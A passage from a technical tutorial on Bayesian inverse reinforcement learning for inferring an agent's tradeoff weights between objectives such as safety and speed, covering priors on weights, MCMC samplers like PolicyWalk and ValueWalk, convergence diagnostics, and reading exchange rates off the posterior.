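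Suppose the analyst decides to measure safety in units ten times as large. The safe road at the first junction is now worth (0.1, 0) instead of (1, 0), and the same agent needs a safety weight ten times as large relative to its speed weight. If w is the old weight on safety, the new one is

w′ = 10w / (10w + 1 − w),

which exceeds 0.5 whenever w exceeds 1/11. So if w is uniform, the chance that the safety weight is above 0.5 rises from 0.50 to 0.91.

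Conversely, an analyst who starts with the large units and puts a uniform prior on w′ gives w only a 9% chance of exceeding 0.5, the condition for preferring the safe road. Two analysts studying the same agent at the same junction could therefore both report a uniform prior, while one starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the agent prefers the safe road and the other starts with odds of 1 to 10.

Fixing β makes the problem worse, because β also depends on the units. Boltzmann choices depend on β and the weights only through their product. When the weights sum to one, β is the sum of that product's entries. For an agent with w = 0.61 and β = 5, the product is (3.05, 1.95). In the larger units it is (30.5, 1.95), so the same agent has a β of about 32. An analyst who kept β at 5 would predict that even an agent with all its weight on safety takes the safe road only 62% of the time. Since the actual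 share was 75%, the most likely weight on safety would be 1, and the analyst would conclude that the agent does not care about speed.

One remedy is to put the prior on the exchange rate. If log(w₁/w₂) has a normal distribution, a change of units shifts the mean by a constant and leaves the variance unchanged, so the analyst can convert the prior exactly. The extension to more objectives is the logistic-normal distribution, which Mohammadi recommends for a different reason. A Dirichlet distribution always makes any two weights negatively correlated, so it cannot represent the belief that an agent who cares about pedestrians probably also cares about cyclists. The logistic-normal distribution can represent this belief through a covariance matrix that the analyst supplies. Mohammadi suggests asking the decision-maker for the matrix or computing it from how the available options score. I would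 not treat these methods as equivalent, because roads that are safe for pedestrians may also be safe for cyclists regardless of how much the agent cares about either group.

### Ways to put objectives on a common scale

When objectives have familiar units, such as minutes and euros, the analyst can keep those units. The weights are then easy to interpret, and the analyst can base a prior on known exchange rates between the units. Many objectives have no such units, so the analyst has to choose a scale.

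Analysts in multi-objective optimisation commonly divide each objective by its achievable range. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) describes the procedure. The analyst optimises each objective alone, scores every resulting solution on all the objectives, and takes each objective's best and worst scores as the ends of its range. A weight then expresses how much the agent cares about moving that objective from its worst score to its best.

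Range scaling ties the weights to the options available. At the second junction, where the fast road is worth (0, 3), it divides speed by three, which makes the junction look identical to the first. An agent with w = 0.61 at the first junction would have w = 0.34 at the second, with no change in its preferences. To combine evidence from both, the analyst must use one range throughout. The worst score is also hard to determine, as *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) notes. That paper compares an approximation with two shortcuts, which take the largest value seen so far or the larger value in the latest pair. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly uses the lowest and highest returns seen during training. A moving range may suit training, where a user supplies the weights, but in inference it would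 make early and late choices evidence about different weight vectors.

In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) learn a reward function from each of several experts and divide it by the absolute return of a policy trained to imitate that expert. They are concerned that large reward values make the likelihood so steep that a single answer could rule out much of the weight space. Under this scaling, equal weights mean that the agent values one expert's usual achievement as much as another's. If an expert performs poorly, its return is small, so the division inflates its reward and an agent with unchanged preferences gets a lower weight on that reward. The scaling is unusable when the return is near zero.

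Shen and colleagues instead subtract each measure's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both estimated from a separate sample of outputs. A weight is then the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in its measure, so it depends on how much the measure varied in that sample. They also divide the differences in each comparison by the largest of them, and so assume that people choose as reliably between two nearly identical texts as between two very different ones if the differences are in the same proportions.

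Subtracting a constant from every option's total does not change the Boltzmann likelihood. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for a fixed β, any other change to the values does, including dividing them all by a constant. Subtracting a constant from every step's reward can also change the likelihood, because longer trips lose more. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, calls constant shifts innocuous only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled.

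### Which weight vectors to allow

Some methods allow weights outside the simplex. They differ in whether a weight can be negative and whether the vector's length can vary.

The length of the weight vector w does not affect the choices of an agent that never errs, so *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) pairs the simplex with the cone of all its positive multiples. With a Boltzmann agent, doubling w has the same effect as doubling β. If the length is free to vary, more consistent behaviour therefore leads to a longer inferred vector. The analyst then does not need to know β exactly, but the prior on length is also a prior on the agent's reliability, even if unintended.

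Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, placed a Dirichlet prior on the rewards of states, replacing the separate Beta distributions of their earlier work. They chose it partly because it clearly separates the reward from the inverse temperature (β). The separation loses no information because, as Shen and colleagues show, any non-negative vector other than zero splits in exactly one way into a total, β, and a set of proportions, w. The analyst can then give β its own prior.

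*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a uniform prior over weights whose absolute values sum to one. The paper calls this set the L1 unit ball, but it is only the ball's surface. To sample from it, the paper draws each weight from a Laplace distribution and divides by the sum of the absolute values. The prior is also uniform on the simplex, which is the part of the surface with no negative weights. But with ten objectives, the simplex is only one of 1,024 equal faces. If the analyst already knows that the agent wants more of every objective, this prior puts 99.9% of its probability on weights that cannot be right.

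*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) uses the L2 sphere, on which weights can be negative and their squares sum to one. A uniform prior on this sphere, restricted to non-negative weights and rescaled so that they sum to one, gives slightly more probability to balanced weights than a uniform prior on the simplex does. With two objectives, the first weight has a 20% chance of exceeding 0.75, compared with 25% on the simplex.

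The length can vary in the other two sets. Peschl and colleagues allow any non-negative vector of length up to one, which is part of a filled ball. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* draws weights from independent standard normal distributions, with no constraint. In both cases, adding objectives makes the assumed agent more reliable. The share of a filled ball with length above 0.9 rises from 19% in two dimensions to 65% in ten. The typical length of a standard normal vector grows with the square root of the number of objectives, from 1.4 for two objectives to 3.2 for ten.

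| Permitted weights | Negative weights | Length can absorb noise | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | No | No | Shen and colleagues |
| Surface of the L1 ball | Yes | No | *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* |
| L2 sphere | Yes | No | *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* |
| Filled ball, non-negative part | No | Yes, up to a limit | Peschl and colleagues |
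| Unconstrained Gaussian | Yes | Yes | *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* |

The simplex is usually the best choice for named objectives, because the analyst can state each one so that more is better (collisions avoided rather than collisions). The analyst needs signed weights only when it is unclear whether the agent seeks or avoids something.

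The same Dirichlet prior over the simplex also works with a different reward model. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2023) puts a Dirichlet prior on weights learned from comparisons, but divides each objective's value by its weight and scores an option by the smallest result. At equal weights, a road worth (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.8 and a road worth (1, 0) scores 0, so this model can explain the balanced choice that no weighted sum could. However, the ratio of its weights describes the proportions the agent wants, not an exchange rate between objectives.

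### An early example: terrain weights for a robot

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) tests two priors for a robot that learns terrain preferences from a person's driving and then meets terrain the person never drove on. A method that only fits the demonstrations leaves the new terrain's weight at its starting value, often zero, so the new terrain may look better than terrain the person avoided.

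The terrains were grass, mud and asphalt. Each weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 64 possible vectors, few enough to compute the posterior for every one. The first prior gave zero probability to the four vectors with three equal weights and 1/60 to each of the others. The second was a Dirichlet density with every α above one and larger values for preferred terrains, but the paper does not report them. Since a Dirichlet distribution needs positive weights that sum to one, the paper exponentiates each vector's entries and divides the results by their sum before evaluating the density. This prior allowed equal weights. It also gave (−2, −2, −1) and (0, 0, 1) the same density, because the conversion cancels any constant added to all three weights.

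The planner needed one weight per terrain, so the robot measured its uncertainty about each weight by the entropy of that weight's posterior, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all four values are equally likely. (The printed formula divides by the logarithm of the number of vectors, but the reported figures fit division by the logarithm of the number of values.) If the scaled entropy was at least 1 − ε, the robot used the lowest permitted weight, −2. Otherwise it used the posterior average.

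A person drove a simulated robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. The experiment used β = 0.3 and ε = 0.01. The baseline, maximum entropy IRL, fits a single set of weights without a prior.

| | Grass weight | Mud weight | Asphalt weight | Share of route in mud, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior without equal weights | −0.258 | −0.687 | 1.000 | 21%, 0%, 0% |
| Dirichlet prior | −0.687 | −1.253 | 1.000 | 6%, 0%, 0% |
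| Maximum entropy IRL | −0.304 | 0 | 0.567 | 31%, 17%, 90% |

In all three tests, the Dirichlet version spent significantly less of its route in mud than the baseline, averaged over five runs. Its route was longer in the second test, at 431 units against 267. The differences in length in the other two tests were not significant.

The entropy rule did not affect these results. Mud's entropy was 0.981 under the uniform prior and 0.797 under the Dirichlet prior, both below the threshold of 0.99, so the robot used posterior averages throughout. Ellis and colleagues report that with ε = 0.05, the uniform version would have set both grass and mud to −2. The robot avoided mud because of the prior. Under the uniform prior, mud's reported average and entropy are exactly what we get if the values −2, −1 and 0 are equally likely and 1 is less likely. Excluding equal weights would produce this distribution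 without any evidence about mud, because asphalt almost certainly has weight 1, so ruling out (1, 1, 1) removes one of the ways for mud to have weight 1 too. The experiment shows that a pessimistic prior about unfamiliar terrain can help a robot avoid bad ground, but the same prior would have sent the robot on detours if the new terrain had been a good gravel road.

The near-certainty about asphalt is also somewhat suspect, because the likelihood as printed omits the normalising sum over trajectories. This omission favours the highest permitted weight for whatever terrain the person drove on most.

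### When equal weights are uninformative

Ellis and colleagues excluded equal weights because, they argued, such weights make any demonstrations look optimal. This requires the features to be indicators that sum to one, so that every place has exactly one terrain, and all trajectories to have the same length. Every step then earns the same reward, so no route is better than another. The first gridworld in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* meets both conditions because each cell has one of eight terrains and there is no end state. With equal weights of 1/8 and a discount factor of 0.9, every policy earns 1.25.

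A robot driving to a destination does not meet the second condition. If every terrain has weight −1, each extra step carries the same penalty and the best route is the shortest. A prior that gives equal weights zero probability rules out the reasonable hypothesis that the robot ignores terrain and only tries to reach its destination.

For objectives like safety and speed, the features do not sum to a constant, and equal weights give definite predictions. At the second junction, an agent with w = 0.5 and β = 5 would take the fast road 99% of the time. Inference with the full likelihood requires no special rule against equal weights, even where they make every option equally good. In that case they predict random choice, so behaviour that consistently favours one option will make them improbable.

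## Drawing samples of weights

With two or three objectives, the analyst can calculate the posterior directly on a grid. For the delivery agent, the analyst multiplies the likelihood by the prior at w = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, then divides each product by their sum. With β = 5 and a uniform prior, the posterior has a mean of 0.617 and a standard deviation of 0.054.

The number of grid points rises quickly with the number of objectives. The times below assume that each likelihood takes a millisecond to compute.

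| Objectives | Weight vectors on a grid with spacing 0.01 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 5,151 | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 176,851 | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 4.6 million | 77 minutes |
| 10 | 4.3 trillion | 135 years |

More data also requires a finer grid. After 2,000 deliveries with the same split, the standard deviation would be about 0.005, and most of the posterior would span only three or four neighbouring grid points. With four or more objectives, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is usually more practical than a grid. It moves randomly through the weight vectors, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

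### Metropolis–Hastings, step by step

The basic MCMC algorithm is Metropolis–Hastings. It needs a proposal distribution q(w′ | w), which gives the probability density of proposing w′ when the chain is at w.

1. Start at any permitted w.
2. Draw a candidate w′ from q(w′ | w).
3. Calculate r = [p(behaviour | w′) p(w′) q(w | w′)] / [p(behaviour | w) p(w) q(w′ | w)].
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below r, move to w′. Otherwise stay at w.
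5. Record the current position, including when the chain has stayed put, and return to step 2.

The posterior's unknown constant cancels in r, but the sum over actions inside the likelihood does not. If the proposal is symmetric, meaning that proposing w′ from w is as likely as proposing w from w′, the two q terms also cancel.

Suppose the delivery agent's chain is at w = 0.60 and adds a normally distributed step to w, which is a symmetric proposal. The candidate is 0.70. With β = 5, the log-likelihood is −11.27 at 0.60 and −12.54 at 0.70. The prior is uniform, so

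r = exp(−12.54 + 11.27) = 0.28.

If the random number is 0.15, the chain moves to 0.70. If the random number is 0.60, the chain stays at its current weight, which is also 0.60, and the analyst records that weight a second time. A candidate outside the range from 0 to 1 has a prior of zero, so the chain always rejects it.

The rule works because it makes moves between any two points equally frequent in both directions. The posterior density at 0.60 is 3.6 times the density at 0.70, so a chain that has reached the posterior distribution visits the area near 0.60 3.6 times as often. It accepts a proposed move from 0.60 to 0.70 with probability 1/3.6, or about 0.28, and always accepts the reverse move. The more frequent visits and lower acceptance rate cancel out, so the distribution stays the same. A chain that starts at an improbable point takes time to reach this distribution, so analysts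 discard the first part of the run, called the burn-in.

The step size determines how quickly the chain explores. For the delivery agent, normal steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have an acceptance rate of about 52%. With a standard deviation of 0.005, the rate would be 97%, but the chain would need over 100 steps to travel one posterior standard deviation, so successive samples would be almost identical. With a standard deviation of 1, the rate would be about 7%, and the chain would mostly repeat the same sample.

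### Staying on the simplex

With several objectives, each step must keep the weights non-negative and summing to one. A simple way to do this is to pick two objectives at random and move a small random amount of weight from one to the other. The proposal is symmetric as long as the chain rejects any move that would make a weight negative. Clipping negative weights to zero instead would repeatedly put the chain exactly on the edge of the simplex, which has zero probability under the posterior.

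Another way is to change coordinates. The log-ratios zᵢ = log(wᵢ/w_k), for every objective except the last, can take any value, and the analyst recovers the weights with

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (1 + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_{k−1})), with w_k = 1 / (1 + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_{k−1})).

The map from z to w is the softmax function with the last coordinate fixed at zero. Any step in z gives a valid weight vector, but equal distances in z do not correspond to equal distances in w. To correct for this, the analyst multiplies the density by the Jacobian, the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches or shrinks volume. Here the Jacobian is the product of all the weights, w₁w₂…w_k.

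For two objectives, the product is w(1 − w), which is 0.24 at w = 0.60 and 0.21 at w = 0.70. If the proposal is symmetric in log-odds rather than in w, the acceptance probability in the worked step becomes 0.28 × 0.21/0.24 = 0.245.

Leaving out the Jacobian has the same effect as lowering every α of a Dirichlet prior by one. If every α was 5, the change is mild. If the prior was uniform, every α becomes zero, and the density rises so steeply near the edges that it integrates to infinity. In the earlier example where both roads use the same amount of fuel, the choices would then not keep the chain from moving the fuel weight ever closer to zero.

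A third approach is to take a normally distributed step in all the weights and rescale the result. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) does this on the L2 sphere. The proposal is symmetric because every vector on the sphere has the same length, so the chance of reaching one from another depends only on the angle between them.

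On the simplex, the analyst would divide by the sum of the weights, and the proposal would no longer be symmetric, because the same noise changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. A vector's length on the simplex ranges from 1 at a corner to 1/√k when all k weights are equal. In the step from 0.60 to 0.70, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each weight, the correct ratio of proposal densities is 1.07, which raises the acceptance probability from 0.28 to 0.30.

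Such errors cancel over a long run if there are only two objectives and the steps are small, but they add up with more objectives. If the target is uniform and the steps are very small, the uncorrected chain settles on a density proportional to 1/‖w‖^(k−2), where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For ten objectives, the density at equal weights is then 10,000 times the density at a corner, where one objective has all the weight. The analyst would therefore conclude that the agent balances its objectives, even though the evidence does not support this. Taking steps in the log-ratios of the weights, or transferring weight between pairs of objectives, avoids the problem.

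### PolicyWalk and its speed guarantee

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, is a Metropolis–Hastings chain on a grid of reward vectors. Its main purpose is to avoid solving the whole Markov decision process at every step. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward vector on the grid and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring reward vectors at random.
3. Work out the Q-values of the current policy under the new rewards. This is quick, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards.
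4. If no action beats the one the policy takes, the policy is still optimal. If some action does, update the policy, starting from the old one.
5. Accept or reject the new rewards by the ratio of posterior densities, and return to step 2.

On the ring road, the two branches are worth (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8). As long as w is below 0.5, the second branch is best and PolicyWalk doesn't need to update the policy. When the chain proposes a move from 0.49 to 0.51, the second branch is worth 0.443 and the first 0.457, so the policy switches. Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm allows an analyst to store the vector of totals for each useful policy, then find the best branch by comparing two dot products. PolicyWalk's shortcut therefore saves little extra computation when the weight vector is short.

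Ramachandran and Amir also proved that PolicyWalk converges quickly under certain conditions, a kind of guarantee that is rare for MCMC. Their result applies to problems with N states, a uniform prior, and rewards between −R_max and R_max, where R_max is of order 1/N. The chain then comes within an error ε of the posterior in on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps.

The proof relies on a lemma by Applegate and Kannan about densities whose logarithm is nearly concave. The lemma's bound on the number of steps grows with exp(2b), where b measures how far the logarithm is from concave. Ramachandran and Amir show that b is at most 2βN·R_max/(1 − γ). This limit is constant when R_max is of order 1/N, but exp(2b) can still be enormous. With β = 5, γ = 0.9 and R_max exactly 1/N, the limit on b is 100, which gives a factor of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. The sampler may be much faster than this upper bound, but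 the bound gives no reason to expect that.

The argument also bounds a sum over the observed choices by N, the number of states, so it applies only when there are at most N observed choices. The density used in the argument omits the sum over actions.

The condition on R_max causes a further problem, because the Boltzmann likelihood depends on β times the rewards. If β stays fixed, smaller rewards make the agent look more random and its choices less informative. With 1,000 states, R_max = 1/1,000 and γ = 0.9, no two Q-values can differ by more than 0.02. With β = 5, the better of two actions is then at most about 1.1 times as probable as the other. Ramachandran and Amir say the condition is "not really a restriction", because the analyst can multiply the rewards by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. This is true of the policy, but multiplying the rewards does change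 the likelihood when β is fixed.

In the delivery agent example, if every reward were a hundredth as large and β stayed at 5, the same 20 choices would give w a posterior mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.287, almost the same as the uniform prior's 0.289. Multiplying the rewards by 100 afterwards would not recover the lost information, because w is a proportion and would not change. Raising β to 500 would restore the original posterior, but it would also raise b a hundredfold, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

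The delivery agent's posterior is easier to sample than the theorem suggests, because its correct log-likelihood is concave, so b is zero and the exponential factor disappears. The same holds whenever the agent makes no further decisions after the observed choice.

### Later samplers

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adapted PolicyWalk to feature weights whose absolute values sum to one. For each pair of weights, the sampler moves 0.01 from one to the other in a random direction, and a weight changes sign if it passes zero. The printed pseudocode mistakenly adds the two signed weights instead of their absolute values. The sampler ran for 10,000 steps, and discarding the first 100 and keeping every 20th left 495 samples. When all weights are non-negative, the method reduces to the pairwise transfers described above, so it suits named objectives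 well.

The paper removed repeated state–action pairs from the demonstrations because frequent pairs could dominate the likelihood. When the demonstrator is nearly perfect, as in most of the paper's experiments, repeats add almost nothing, so removing them does little harm. But when the agent is fallible, the analyst should keep the repeats, because frequencies are the main evidence about the strength of its preferences. For the delivery agent, removing repeats would reduce 15 safe choices and five fast ones to one of each, and the most likely w would fall from 0.61 to 0.5.

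Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), introduced by Brown and colleagues in 2020, uses ranked demonstrations as data instead of single actions. Its likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model for pairwise comparisons, so it needs only each demonstration's feature totals. The sampler computes these totals once. Evaluating a new weight vector then takes one dot product per demonstration and no planning. With 12 demonstrations of an Atari game, 66 comparisons and 64 learned features, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Brown and colleagues estimate that ordinary Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one sample.

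The speed comes from the likelihood, not from how the chain moves, so an analyst with a few named objectives gets the same benefit from any sampler. The kind of data available matters more. Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with ordinary Bayesian IRL on 100 small gridworlds with four feature weights, measuring how much reward the resulting policy lost. With 20 random trajectories ranked by quality, the loss was 0.006 for Bayesian REX and 3.078 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. With 20 optimal demonstrations, the loss was 0.034 for Bayesian REX, which had to construct comparisons with random behaviour, and 0.009 for ordinary Bayesian IRL.

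The main runs for Atari had 200,000 steps. Brown and colleagues discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th of the rest, or 9,750 samples, to reduce the correlation between them. The usual step size was 0.005, which is small for 64 weights. If the chain explored the whole sphere and accepted every step, samples 20 steps apart would still have a correlation of 0.98, and the 9,750 would carry only about as much information as 80 independent samples. The true figure may be higher because a real posterior covers less of the sphere. Thinning saves storage but leaves the samples correlated when the steps are this short.

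ValueWalk, the 2024 method by Bajgar and colleagues described earlier, proposes Q-values and derives the rewards from them. Its density includes a determinant that corrects for the change of coordinates, as w(1 − w) does for log-odds. It also replaces random steps with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the log-posterior to make distant proposals that still have a good chance of acceptance. Bajgar and colleagues also tested PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to separate the effects of the two improvements. The table gives the seconds each method needed for the equivalent of one independent sample, in gridworlds where every state had its own unknown reward.

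| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

In the largest gridworld, following the gradient made PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and working with Q-values made it another 24 times as fast. Only the first improvement carries over to a short weight vector, because most sets of Q-values then correspond to no weights. The gradient of the log-likelihood is easy to compute. It is β times the sum, over all observed choices, of q(s, a) for the chosen action minus the average q under the model's action probabilities, where q(s, a) is the vector of totals from taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for w. The analyst can use this gradient to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the log-ratios, after adding the terms for the prior and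 the Jacobian.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, who developed ValueWalk, made the same choice in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for a gridworld in which only the rewards of mud, water and lava were unknown, and ValueWalk for gridworlds in which every state had a separate reward. With three unknown rewards, 100 warm-up steps and 200 samples took about five seconds on one processor thread. In a gridworld with 100 unknown rewards, 100 warm-up steps and 1,000 samples took about five minutes.

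Bajgar and colleagues published the most recent method, Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), in August 2026. QVIRL assumes that the posterior over Q-values is roughly Gaussian, fits the Gaussian by gradient descent instead of drawing samples from a chain, and derives the rewards from the fitted distribution. This allows it to learn from raw pixels in Atari games, which are far beyond what MCMC on Q-values can handle.

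Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL's accuracy on 100 random gridworlds with 64 states, using 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference. QVIRL's 90% credible intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states, against 88.8% for ValueWalk and 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method. QVIRL was less accurate in the tails. They also chose policies to do well in the worst 10% of cases. In those cases, the policies based on QVIRL scored 49.7 and the ones based on ValueWalk scored 62.1, on a scale where the best policy for the true reward scores 100 under that reward.

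An analyst with five named objectives gains little from QVIRL, since MCMC can finish in seconds and does not require assuming a shape for the posterior. A Gaussian fitted directly to the weights would put some probability on negative values. Fitting it to the log-ratios would prevent this, but it still could not represent a posterior with two peaks.

### Checking that the chain has converged

A chain can look stable without having covered the whole posterior. Suppose the earlier agent chooses the ring road over a road worth (0.5, 0.5) on all 20 of 20 trips. With β = 5, this behaviour is about 270,000 times as probable at w = 0 or w = 1 as at w = 0.5. The posterior has one peak at each end, and a chain that takes small steps will almost never cross from one to the other. If it starts at w = 0.9, it will give an average near 0.94 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. An analyst who ran only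 this chain would conclude that the agent cares mostly about safety.

The usual safeguard is to run several chains from widely separated starting points and compare them with R-hat, also called the potential scale reduction factor. For chains of equal length, it is approximately

R̂ = √(1 + (variance of the chains' averages) / (average variance within a chain)).

If the chains agree, the variance between their means is close to zero and R̂ is close to 1. In the ring-road example, one chain near 0.06 and another near 0.94 would give an R̂ of about 11. But if both started near the same end, R̂ would be close to 1 even though neither had explored the other end. With a short weight vector, the analyst can first evaluate the posterior at a few thousand random points, then start the chains at the points with the highest values in different regions. Occasionally drawing a proposal uniformly from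 the simplex also lets a chain jump between peaks.

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) showed in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the traditional R̂ also fails when the chains have different variances or heavy tails. It doesn't distinguish between two chains that both average 0.5, even if one has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 0.3. Their version replaces each sample with its rank among all chains, and also compares how far the samples in each chain lie from the median. Heavy tails matter for tradeoffs because the ratio of two weights can have a very heavy tail when the denominator may be close to zero.

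In *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022) compared the chains at each quantile, which catches some failures that other versions of R̂ miss. A good R̂ still shows only that the chains agree with one another, and the researchers call the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

The effective sample size of N correlated samples is the number of independent samples that would estimate the average equally well. It equals N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)), where ρₜ is the correlation between samples t steps apart. The standard error of an estimated average is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size. For the delivery agent, an effective sample size of 100 gives a standard error of 0.005, which is small compared with the posterior standard deviation of 0.054. Estimating the ends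 of a credible interval takes more samples, because few samples fall near them.

None of these measures can detect an error in the code, since chains that all sample the wrong distribution can still agree with each other. A quick test is to run the sampler without data, which should return the prior. With ten objectives and a uniform prior, each weight should average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.09. This test will usually reveal a missing Jacobian or an uncorrected rescaling step. For two objectives, the analyst can also compare the samples with the grid.

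The most thorough test is to recover known weights. The analyst draws a weight vector from the prior, simulates an agent that chooses according to the assumed likelihood, runs the sampler on the agent's choices, and repeats this a few hundred times. If everything works, the 90% credible intervals should contain the true weights about 90% of the time. To test the likelihood as well, the analyst needs to write separate code for the simulated agent, because an error shared by the simulator and the sampler can go unnoticed.

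Checking the weights themselves, rather than a related quantity, is important. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* tested its sampler on trajectories from two simulated experts with different weights. In a trial run of 300 rounds of updates, the sampler found three groups instead of two. In the main run of 500 rounds, it found two groups and assigned every trajectory to the right one. The paper concluded that the shorter run had ended while the sampler was still in a temporary grouping.

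The main run's inferred weights pointed in directions almost unrelated to the true ones, although the paper describes the weights as accurately recovered. The paper's own error measure, the distance between the true and inferred weight vectors after scaling each to length one, averaged 1.355. Two vectors at right angles are 1.414 apart. The small step size may be part of the reason. With steps of 0.01, 500 updates would typically move each weight by only about 0.2 even if the chain accepted all of them, while the prior had a standard deviation of 1.

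## Reading tradeoffs off the posterior

For the delivery agent with β = 5 and a uniform prior, the posterior peaks at w = 0.61 and has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The peak plus or minus two standard deviations gives a 95% credible interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.71. The posterior's right tail is slightly longer, so the interval with exactly 2.5% of the probability on each side is 0.52 to 0.73.

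The exchange rate w/(1 − w) is easier to interpret than the weight w alone, because it is the amount of speed the agent would give up for one unit of safety.

| | Weight on safety | Units of speed per unit of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5th percentile | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| Median | 0.61 | 1.59 |
| 97.5th percentile | 0.73 | 2.70 |

The rougher interval of 0.51 to 0.71 converts to about 1.0 to 2.4. All these figures assume β = 5, and another value would change them.

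The analyst calculates the ratio for each sample from the chain, sorts the results and reads off the percentiles. *What is in a Price?* (2025) does the same with product features, dividing each feature's coefficient by the coefficient on price to get a distribution in dollars. Economists call such a ratio a marginal rate of substitution. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, points out that any attribute can serve as the unit of account, not only money. The delivery agent's tradeoff can equally be expressed as 0.37 to 0.93 units of safety per unit of speed.

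The average of the sampled ratios is a poor summary. A uniform prior leaves a tiny but positive density at w = 1, where speed has no weight and the ratio is infinite. This makes the true average infinite, although the average of ten thousand samples would probably be about 1.67 and look stable. The median and percentiles don't have this problem.

Percentiles also convert exactly from weights to exchange rates, but peaks and highest-density intervals (the shortest intervals with the stated probability) do not. Druilhet and Marin (2007) give an extreme example in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*. After one success in one trial, with a uniform prior on the probability of success, the most probable value is 1. If the analyst works with the log-odds instead, the peak corresponds to a probability of 2/3. With the odds, which have the same form as the exchange rate, it corresponds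 to 1/3. The effect is small for the delivery agent, where the peak of w converts to a rate of 1.56 and the density of the rate peaks at 1.48.

### Which objective counts for more

The probability that one objective outweighs another is the share of samples in which its weight is larger. For the delivery agent, there is a 99% probability that safety outweighs speed. This comparison depends on the units, so it is clearer to state it as an exchange rate. There is a 99% probability that the agent would give up more than one unit of speed for a unit of safety, and a 17% probability that it would give up more than two.

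*Bayesian best-worst method* (Mohammadi and Rezaei, 2019) uses such probabilities to rank the criteria of a group of decision-makers. It attaches a confidence level to every pair of criteria and draws the result as a directed graph, called a credal ranking. A full order can be less probable than any of its pairs. If A outweighs B and B outweighs C, each with a probability of 90%, the order A, B, C may have a probability of only 80%. The analyst can find the actual figure by calculating the share of samples with that order.

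Separate intervals for each weight can hide how the weights are related. In the earlier example where both roads use the same amount of fuel, the choices determine only that the safety weight is about 0.22 above the speed weight. The safety weight can be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.61 and the speed weight anywhere from 0 to 0.39, but they rise and fall together, so the gap stays the same. A reader who saw only the two ranges might think that either objective could count for more, because the ranges overlap.

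The exchange rate between them is much less certain. It is 1.56 if fuel has no weight, and it has no upper limit, because the speed weight may be close to zero. An analyst with several objectives should therefore plot the samples for each pair of weights, or at least report their correlations. A Dirichlet distribution fitted to these samples would lose the pattern, since it makes every pair of weights negatively correlated.

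### Uncertainty that more choices do not remove

The delivery agent's interval for the exchange rate is wide, at 1.07–2.70, because it is based on only 20 choices. After 2,000 deliveries with the same split, it would shrink to about 1.50–1.63.

Other uncertainty does not shrink. Consider again the agent that never errs and takes the safe road at the first junction and the fast road at the second. Every w between 0.5 and 0.75 fits these choices equally well, so the posterior is the prior, cut off at 0.5 and 0.75 and rescaled, and a million more trips through the same junctions would leave it unchanged. The exchange rate lies between 1 and 3, and its distribution within that range depends on the prior:

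| Prior | Probability that w is above 0.625, given that it is between 0.5 and 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Uniform on w | 50% |
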